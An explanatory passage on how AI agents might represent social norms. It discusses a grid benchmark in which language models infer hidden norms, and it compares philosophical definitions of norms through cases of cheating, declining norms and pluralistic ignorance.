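The test takes place on a grid that represents a café, a bank or one of eight other places. A newcomer has two errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving by a door. Between five and nine other agents go about their own business under a hidden norm. When an agent breaks the norm, a red X appears over it for one step. The newcomer loses 20 points for a violation and gains 10 for each errand, so it never gains by breaking the norm to finish sooner.

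The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a language model can't recognise them from its training data. They fall into four families:

| Family | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Everyone must leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on turns divisible by three |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter must zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | At most two agents may be in a marked zone at once |

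The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café, writing down after each step what it thinks the norm is. It then faces new episodes in the same café and in an unfamiliar place, and can no longer revise its belief. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer completes both errands and never breaks the norm. The shortest route breaks the norm in every episode, so a newcomer that ignores the norm can't succeed by luck.

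| Newcomer | Joint success, same café | Joint success, new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four smaller open models | 0% to 3.3% | 0% to 4.0% |
| Trial-and-error learners, trained separately on each norm | 8.0% and 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Best human attempt at each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |
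| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |

The errands were easy for Claude Opus 5, which completed 95.7% of them in the café. GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when Li and colleagues told it the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. The human score is higher than a typical person would get because it counts only the best of about four attempts at each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25.

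The models' written beliefs improved most after the newcomer itself had broken the norm, less after it had seen others get an X, and hardly at all after it had seen others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this belief for 56 steps, while other agents made 173 moves that contradicted it without getting an X, and revised it only when it got an X itself. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, or about equally on others' violations and their own.

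Li and colleagues also trained a small model on some of the norms and tested it on others from the same family. Its joint success rose from 0% to at most 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behavior.

A newcomer should also be able to tell a norm from a habit. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly and gave all the other agents a habit that nobody enforced. The model still had perfect scores on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result in a different setting. A newcomer tried to discuss exam questions with a group of language models that answered "No response" unless its messages followed a hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" for "because". When the group also had habits, the newcomer copied them along with the norm. In one case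 the only rule was to include a certain symbol, but the newcomer concluded that every message also needed a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish".

The kind of sanction may explain part of the difference. An X marks a specific move as the agent makes it, whereas a refusal to answer could be a response to anything in the message. Real disapproval is often more like the refusal. Wynn and colleagues also used different models, and Li and colleagues tested the habit only on norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered.

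In NormGym, sanctions define the norm and are also the main evidence for it, while compliance is only evidence. But sanctions and compliance never diverge much in the test. All but one of the other agents follow the norm, every violation draws an X, and the agents agree on what deserves one. A high score would therefore not show that a model can cope with a community that ignores its own rules.

### Norms that nobody has broken

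Malle and colleagues' coffee shop has a norm against cutting the line although nobody has ever cut it. The models give different answers about such a shop:

| Model | Compliance | Sanctions | Does the shop have the norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod | part of the definition | part of the definition | undefined, unless readiness to punish is enough |
| Tan and Ong | effect and evidence | effect and evidence | it can |
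| Oldenburg and Tan | what a belief in the norm is about, and evidence | none in the experiments | yes |
| Leibo and colleagues | evidence at most | part of the definition, and evidence | only if people convey disapproval of line-cutting in some other way |
| NormGym | evidence | part of the definition, and evidence | yes, but a newcomer may not discover it |

If nobody in the shop cuts in line, the share of line-cutters who get punished is zero out of zero, so it is undefined under Axelrod's wording. Counting people's readiness to punish, which the simulations already do, would solve this. The norm would then exist in the shop, but it would be hard to tell whether people who are ready to object also demand that others comply.

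Leibo and colleagues can accept the example more easily than their definition suggests, because they count many kinds of behavior as sanctions. Customers who complain to each other about people cutting in line at the airport are sanctioning line-cutting, even though nobody has ever cut in line in the shop. If nobody anywhere had ever expressed a view on line-cutting, queuing would at most be a convention. Malle and colleagues could hardly object, since it would be hard to say in what sense the customers demanded queuing of each other.

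In NormGym, the program would mark any violation with an X, so a norm that no one breaks exists there too. But a newcomer would see only compliance, from which the tested models learned almost nothing, so it would probably have to break the norm to discover it. Li and colleagues put a rule-breaker into every learning phase so that there would be violations to observe. Tan and Ong's observer could learn more from compliance in the coffee shop, because it would also consider that customers would rather not wait.

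It is harder for Malle and colleagues to say whether a norm that nobody breaks would last. In the metanorms game, players' readiness to punish drifted away during a long spell without defections, and the norm lasted longer when players had more reason to break it. But those players can express a demand only by punishing. People in a coffee shop can also put up a sign, tell their children to wait their turn, or gossip about how people behaved at the airport, even if nobody in the shop has pushed in.

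## Cases where conduct and demand diverge

The models differ more when people demand one thing of each other and do another. A coffee shop where nobody cuts the line is a fairly easy test for the models, because its customers do what they want each other to do.

### Four rules at one university

Suppose a university has 1,000 students and both thresholds of the joint definition are 50%. The rules and figures below are invented and cover every combination of conduct and demand. The last column shows what an agent would store in Olson and Forbus's format if it had heard accurate reports.

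| Rule | Follow it | Demand it | Joint definition | Separate-conditions model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop writing when the exam ends | 98% | 90% | norm | obligatory, often: injunctive and descriptive norm |
| Sit in the same seat every week | 85% | 3% | no norm | optional, often: descriptive norm only |
| Do the reading before a seminar | 25% | 80% | no norm | obligatory, rarely: injunctive norm only |
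| Wear a gown to lectures | 1% | 2% | no norm | optional, never: neither |

The models agree about the exam and the gowns and differ only in wording about the seats. Olson and Forbus would call the seating pattern a descriptive norm, and Malle and colleagues would call it a collective habit. A newcomer could learn from either description that she may sit where she likes, although the person who usually sits there may object.

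Most students insist on the reading but few do it, so it fails the joint definition but is an injunctive norm for Olson and Forbus. Brennan and colleagues, who define norms by attitudes, would also accept it as a norm, provided that enough students know how many others think they should do the reading. Theorists who define norms by sanctions disagree about this case. For Leibo and colleagues, the reading is a norm if students generally show disapproval of people who turn up unprepared. For Axelrod, it is at most a weak one, however often students complain, because his definition also requires that people usually comply.

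### Cheating

Olson and Forbus give the example of cheating, which they say happens quite often although most people judge it impermissible. Whether the rule against cheating counts as a norm under the joint definition depends on how many people cheat and how many judge it impermissible, but they give no figures for either.

If 950 of the 1,000 students condemn cheating and also demand that others refrain from it, which is not quite the same thing, then only 50 students don't do both. So if 300 students cheat, at least 250 of them condemn cheating and demand that others refrain from it.

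Most people would say cheating is common at this university, but 70% of the students comply with the rule against it and 95% demand compliance, so the rule easily meets the joint definition. It also meets the stricter version, which requires the same people to comply and demand compliance, because at least 65% of the students do both.

With 700 cheats, the verdicts split:

| | 300 cheats | 700 cheats |
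|---|---|---|
| Students who comply | 70% | 30% |
| Students who demand compliance | 95% | 95% |
| Students who do both | 65% to 70% | 25% to 30% |
| Joint definition | norm against cheating | no norm |
| Separate-conditions model | injunctive norm | injunctive norm |
| Attitude account | norm, if students know each other's attitudes | the same |

Under the joint definition, the norm disappears with the 501st cheat, even if students' views of cheating and what they say to a cheat they catch stay the same. A defender of the definition could lower the compliance threshold to 25%, and the university with 700 cheats would again count as having the norm. But a lower threshold excludes fewer cases, and at some point it is hard to see why the definition needs a compliance condition.

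These figures count the students who cheat, but a norm frame records how often people cheat, and a university with more cheats can have less cheating. Suppose each university has 1,000 students, who each sit ten exams. If 300 students at one university cheat in all ten, 30% of its exam papers are dishonest. If 700 students at the other cheat once each, only 7% are. An agent that recorded frequency would therefore give the second university the lower prevalence.

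If a follower is someone who never cheats, then under the joint definition the university where 30% of papers are dishonest has the norm, but the university where 7% are dishonest does not. If a follower only has to be honest nine times out of ten, all 1,000 students at the second university are followers, and both universities have the norm.

The term "descriptive norm" is also ambiguous. If 300 of 1,000 students habitually cheat, psychologists would call honesty the descriptive norm, but Olson and Forbus's program would record cheating as the descriptive norm if an informant told it that students often cheat. Both descriptions are defensible, but a robot would be wrong to conclude from the program's record that most students cheat.

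### The "optimal world assumption"

After quoting the joint definition, Olson and Forbus write that they "do not make such an optimal world assumption" and that the evaluation of a behaviour need not align with its prevalence. They don't spell the objection out any further, but their example suggests an argument like this:

1. Under the joint definition, a rule is a norm only if enough people follow it and enough people demand that others follow it.
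2. Most people demand that others not cheat.
3. People cheat quite often.
4. So not enough people follow the rule against cheating.
5. So, under the joint definition, there is no norm against cheating.
6. But there is a norm against cheating.
7. So the joint definition is correct only in a world where people do what they demand of each other.

The first premise is the definition. The second is plausible for most schools, but Olson and Forbus's evidence for it is that people *judge* cheating impermissible, and some people who judge it so would never say anything to a cheater.

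The step from 3 to 4 is the weak point. "Quite often" is compatible with 70% compliance, as the first set of figures shows, and in that case the joint definition gives the result Olson and Forbus want. Cheating is a counterexample only where most people do it, or where the threshold for compliance is very high. Speeding on a road where most drivers exceed the limit would be a safer counterexample, if those drivers also demanded that others slow down.

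The main dispute is over the sixth premise. Someone who already accepts the joint definition will reply that the university with 700 cheats used to have a norm against cheating, or that it has an ideal of honesty but no norm. Brennan and colleagues use the example of pool-going Moldovans to make this reply look absurd, and for many readers they succeed. But premise 6 rests on a judgement about how to use the word "norm", and Olson and Forbus don't argue for it separately.

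A world that fits the joint definition perfectly need not be optimal in any ordinary sense. *Diagnosing Norms* describes societies in which families marry off very young girls, and neighbours blame or ostracise families who wait. Conduct and demand agree there, and the result is terrible. The assumption Olson and Forbus object to is therefore better described as one that conduct and demand are aligned.

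Someone could accept the joint definition, which requires both compliance and mutual demand, and still believe that people ignore nearly everything they demand of one another. They would only have to conclude that there are few norms. Similarly, defining a bachelor as an unmarried man doesn't imply that men are generally unmarried.

The objection is much stronger as a criticism of an agent's design. Suppose an agent records demands only in its list of norms, and a rule must pass the tests of both compliance and mutual demand to be listed. The agent then has no record of demands that most people ignore, and will behave as if people obeyed every demand in its community. That is close enough to an "optimal world assumption", but it results from the requirement for listing a rule rather than from the definition of "norm".

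### What the disagreement changes

Malle and colleagues want the agent to keep separate numbers for compliance and demand, partly because demand can outlast compliance. The agent could record, for example, that 95% of students demand honesty but only 30% practise it.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the agent does with a rule that fails the definition. Malle and colleagues describe the two numbers as properties *of a norm*, so one designer might conclude that the agent should delete both when compliance falls below the threshold. Another might keep every rule with its numbers and use the definition only to decide which rules to call norms. The 2020 format fits the second design better because it includes both numbers and sets no minimum for either.

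Under the second design, most of the disagreement with Olson and Forbus is about wording. Suppose that two robots at the university with 700 cheats both store "95% demand, 30% comply". One reports an injunctive norm that people mostly break, and the other reports a demand without a norm. Both expect the same students to cheat and the same students to complain, and both will refuse to cheat if their designers tell them to respect strong demands. Calling the habit of sitting in the same seat a "descriptive norm" is also a difference in wording.

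With an entry requirement, the robots differ in what they store and therefore in what they can predict. Suppose a robot carries books around a study hall during a take-home test, and a student asks it to deliver a sheet of answers to a friend. Twenty other students can see the robot. If 95% of them object to cheating and one in ten of those would speak up, the chance that at least one protests is 1 − 0.905²⁰, or about 86%. A robot that had deleted the demand along with the norm would have no reason to expect a protest.

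The robot would also have no reason to refuse, because it would have lost the prohibition that should have stopped it. If the number of cheats hovered around 500, the robot might refuse in one term and help in the next, baffling students whose opinion of cheating had not changed all year.

Leaving out compliance also causes errors, as in Olson's example of a man who believes in shoes but never wears them. An agent that stored only evaluations would wrongly predict that 700 students would be honest, and would give poor advice to a lecturer deciding whether to hold the test in a supervised room.

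Knowing the rates of both compliance and demand doesn't settle how the robot should act. It seems right to refuse to help with cheating however many students cheat, because cheating harms the honest ones. It is less obvious that the robot should keep reminding students to do the reading. Eighty per cent of them demand it in principle, but three quarters of them would get the reminders. A designer has to decide when widespread non-compliance weakens the case for enforcing a demand, and an agent can apply that decision only if it knows about both.

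### Norms in decline

Malle and colleagues mention lingering demand in a single clause, citing a journal issue on changing norms without describing a case. An invented example shows how much the models can differ over time. In a street of 100 households, residents expect each other to sweep the pavement in front of their doors. Over twenty years they gradually stop sweeping, and later they stop minding when others don't sweep. Each week, one randomly chosen resident passes each unswept door and complains if they still demand sweeping.

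| Year | Sweep | Demand it | Complaints per week | Joint definition | Injunctive norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 9 | norm | yes |
| 5 | 65 | 88 | 31 | norm | yes |
| 10 | 45 | 85 | 47 | no norm | yes |
| 15 | 20 | 70 | 56 | no norm | yes |
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 27 | no norm | no |

Under the joint definition, the norm ends shortly before year 10, when sweepers become a minority. For Olson and Forbus, an injunctive norm lasts until some time after year 15. A household that moved in at year 10 and did not sweep, relying on the joint definition, would face an 85% chance of a complaint every week. On Axelrod's account, the norm weakens as people stop sweeping and weakens further once they stop complaining, but it has no end date.

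Complaints peak in year 15, when only 20 households still sweep, because there are more unswept doors to complain about. Support for the rule has already fallen by more than a fifth, but an agent that measured demand by the number of complaints would conclude that the norm had been getting stronger for fifteen years. Dividing complaints by violations corrects this, since 56 complaints about 80 unswept doors gives 70%, the true figure. The agent therefore needs to know how many households comply before it can estimate demand.

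The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social norms gives an example that seems to favour the joint definition. A large group of thieves moves into a community with strict norms of honesty. In time, the residents stop expecting honesty from anyone and find no reason to be honest themselves. According to the entry, the norms would then probably cease to exist, because a norm's strength lies in many people following it.

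This prediction seems right, but it doesn't decide between the models. If the residents have also stopped demanding honesty, the rule now belongs in the bottom row of the university table, where nobody claims there is a norm. A test of the compliance condition would need a town where residents stole from each other but still demanded honesty of each other. People in such a town might well say that it still had a norm and was failing to live up to it.

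Demand can also disappear before compliance does. *Diagnosing Norms* mentions white wedding dresses as a social norm that may have reverted to a custom. If most brides still wear white but nobody would mind if they didn't, the rule fails the demand condition while compliance remains high. Olson and Forbus would say it has changed from an injunctive norm into a merely descriptive one. Under all the models except those based only on conduct, the obligation has gone.

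When a norm is new, people often demand the conduct before most of them comply. *Diagnosing Norms* discusses villages where people relieve themselves in the open because it is convenient. Switching to latrines brings little benefit unless nearly everyone does it, so villagers need to expect one another to use them and to believe that the others think they should. Suppose a village has just agreed to switch and everyone demands it of everyone else, but only a third of the latrines are ready, so most people still go outdoors. Under the joint definition, the village has no norm yet. Neither does a village where most people go outdoors and no one has ever discussed the matter, but a health worker deciding where to send help would want to distinguish between the two.

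### When everyone is wrong about everyone else

In the cases so far, people knew roughly what the others wanted. In **pluralistic ignorance**, most members of a group privately hold one view and wrongly believe that most of the others hold a different one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social norms cites a finding, reported by Dawes in 1972, that all the landlords in a set of interviews said they would rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only 50% of other landlords would. Some may have given the answer that sounded best, but if they were sincere and typical, they badly underestimated how many other landlords would rent to such a couple.

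The landlords said they would accept unmarried couples. Suppose instead that the landlords of two towns all turn such couples away. None of them personally objects, but each is afraid of what the others would think. In the first town, nobody ever mentions the subject. In the second, landlords keep up appearances by scolding anyone thinking of letting to an unmarried couple.

| Model | Silent town | Scolding town |
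|---|---|---|
| Joint definition | no norm, unless a silent expectation is a demand | norm |
| Separate-conditions model, based on what people say | descriptive norm only | descriptive and injunctive norm |
| Olson's later model, based on private belief | no obligation | no obligation |
| Brennan and colleagues (attitudes) | no norm | no norm |
| Bicchieri (expectations) | norm | norm |
| Leibo and colleagues (sanctions) | no norm, unless landlords have met disapproval elsewhere | norm |

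Under the joint definition, the scolding town's rule is a norm, which is a sensible result. The landlords follow the rule and demand that others follow it too, and they would soon scold a newcomer who broke it. Their demands are insincere, but the definition doesn't require sincerity. On the attitude account, there is no norm because nobody has the relevant attitude, which seems odd in a town where landlords constantly scold each other.

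In the silent town, the joint definition does less well. The landlords behave exactly as they would under a norm, and for the same reason, which is what they believe other landlords expect. Bicchieri's conditions capture this and the others mostly don't. There is some evidence that such beliefs matter. According to the encyclopedia entry, Warner and DeFleur found in 1969 that discriminatory behaviour depended mainly on what people believed society says they should do, rather than what they personally thought was right.

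The landlords' beliefs about what others demand are thus a third quantity, distinct from conduct and from actual demand. Olson and Forbus's frames have no slot for these beliefs. Malle and colleagues allow for mistaken beliefs about compliance but don't propose a matching record of beliefs about demand. An agent that doesn't represent beliefs about demand would confuse the scolding town with a town where the landlords mean what they say.

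A published survey of the landlords' real opinions would reveal the difference. In the scolding town, landlords would learn that nobody minds, and the rule might collapse within weeks. In a town of sincere objectors, the survey would confirm what everyone thought and probably strengthen the rule. A model that stored only conduct and demand would predict the same reaction in both towns.

### Whether people keep the two apart

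A designer might hope to copy how people handle these cases. Experiments suggest that people distinguish what is common from what others approve of, but that their beliefs about one affect their beliefs about the other.

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, studied what people do when conduct and demand conflict. They used dictator games, in which one player divides some money and the other has to accept the division, and pushed dictators' expectations towards either selfishness or fairness. *Diagnosing Norms* describes one way to manipulate expectations in such an experiment, in which the experimenter tells one group how earlier participants behaved, tells a control group nothing, and compares their choices. When what dictators expected others to do conflicted with what they thought others considered right, their expectations about conduct significantly predicted their own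 choices. Their expectations about what others considered right had no significant effect once the analysis took expected conduct into account.

At the university where 700 students cheat, this suggests that a new student's behaviour will depend more on the 70% who cheat than on the 95% who object. An agent predicting conduct therefore needs the compliance figure most when it differs from the demand figure. But demands have little force in a dictator game, because the other player can't refuse the offer.

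The encyclopedia entry describes another experiment, by Bicchieri and Chavez in 2010, that used a version of the ultimatum game, in which a responder can reject a proposer's offer and leave both with nothing. Proposers could offer an equal split of $5 each, keep $8 and offer $2, or let a coin decide. Most participants believed that the others considered both the equal split and the coin fair. Proposers chose the coin more often when responders could see whether they had used it than in the other versions. When responders knew about the coin but couldn't tell whether it had been used, the most common choice was to keep $8 and offer $2. The proposers evidently knew what the others thought fair and acted on it mainly when the others could check.

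Both experiments treat the two expectations as separate in a participant's mind. *Bidirectional associations between descriptive and injunctive norms* (Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas, 2015) questioned how separate they are. Participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how readily people sort words when two categories share a response key. Faster sorting suggests that people associate the categories, and participants strongly associated "common" with "moral". In later experiments, participants who learned that a behaviour was common tended to infer that it was morally required, and vice versa. Participants also tended to mix up the two kinds of information in recall tasks.

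Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018) ran nine experiments for *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* to test whether the frequency of a behaviour affects how moral people judge it to be. Participants consistently judged generous and even selfish behaviour to be more moral when it was common than when it was rare.

The most detailed results come from six online studies with 2,671 participants in total, reported in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024). Participants rated how much others approve of a behaviour and how moral it is, learned that either 20% or 80% of people were doing it, and then rated it again. Ratings rose after the 80% figure and fell by a smaller amount after the 20% figure.

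Participants also changed their estimate of what other people consider moral more readily than their own judgement. The silent town's situation could have arisen this way. A landlord who sees every other landlord turn couples away concludes that they must disapprove of such couples, without coming to disapprove himself. The frequency of a behaviour also influenced judgements about fairness and conventions more than judgements about harm or personal preferences. Deutchman and colleagues had predicted this from Bicchieri's view that moral norms and preferences don't depend on what others do. The result also suggests that open cheating would erode the demand for honesty faster if students saw cheating as a breach of convention than if they saw it as harming somebody.

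The rise was larger than the fall, which may also help to explain why demand lingers. If people's approval of a behaviour rises more when it becomes common than it falls when it becomes rare, a norm that is losing followers should lose approval slowly. This is speculative, because the studies gave participants short descriptions and a single piece of information, rather than twenty years of seeing pavements go unswept. They also measured what participants said they would do, not what they did.

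*The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* uses survey data from 31 countries. More than 35,000 people rated eight questionable behaviours, such as cheating on taxes and having casual sex, on how frequent and how justified they are. People who thought a behaviour was more frequent tended to think it was more justified. The survey can't show which belief came first. Someone who cheats on taxes also has a motive to believe both that it's justified and that everyone does it.

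People can still distinguish how common a behaviour is from whether others approve of it. Participants in Deutchman and colleagues' studies adjusted their ratings of approval, which they wouldn't have needed to do if approval were just another name for frequency. People also easily understand the sentence "everyone does it, but it's wrong". The findings are better evidence about how people estimate a value they don't know. Someone who knows only that a behaviour is common will guess that others approve of it, which is roughly what Malle and colleagues' linear formula does. The formula therefore has some support as a description of human psychology, but an agent that used it would make the same mistake people do.

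Even an agent that avoids the formula can make the same mistake if its informants do. Suppose a robot at the university asks 100 students whether others there object to cheating, and 95% of students do object. Forty of those asked know the true state of opinion, and 38 of them say yes. The other 60 don't know and guess from what most students do. If 300 students cheat, all 60 say yes, and the robot hears 98 yeses. If 700 cheat, all 60 say no, and it hears 38. Reported demand falls from 98% to 38%, while actual demand stays at 95%. Participants in the experiments only adjusted their views, so real informants would produce a less extreme error, but in the same direction.

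Recording demand separately from conduct doesn't help if the answers about demand are really guesses about conduct. Asking each student "Do *you* object to cheating?" would help, because people's own judgements of a behaviour depend less on how common it is than their beliefs about others' judgements do. The robot could then add up the answers. Also asking what they think other students demand would be better still, since a large gap between that and what they themselves demand indicates pluralistic ignorance.

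NormGym and *Reading the Room* tested language models only on behaviour that is common but not demanded. A version of NormGym in which most agents broke a rule, but breaking it still drew a red X, would test behaviour that is demanded but uncommon. It would also more closely match Olson and Forbus's objection.
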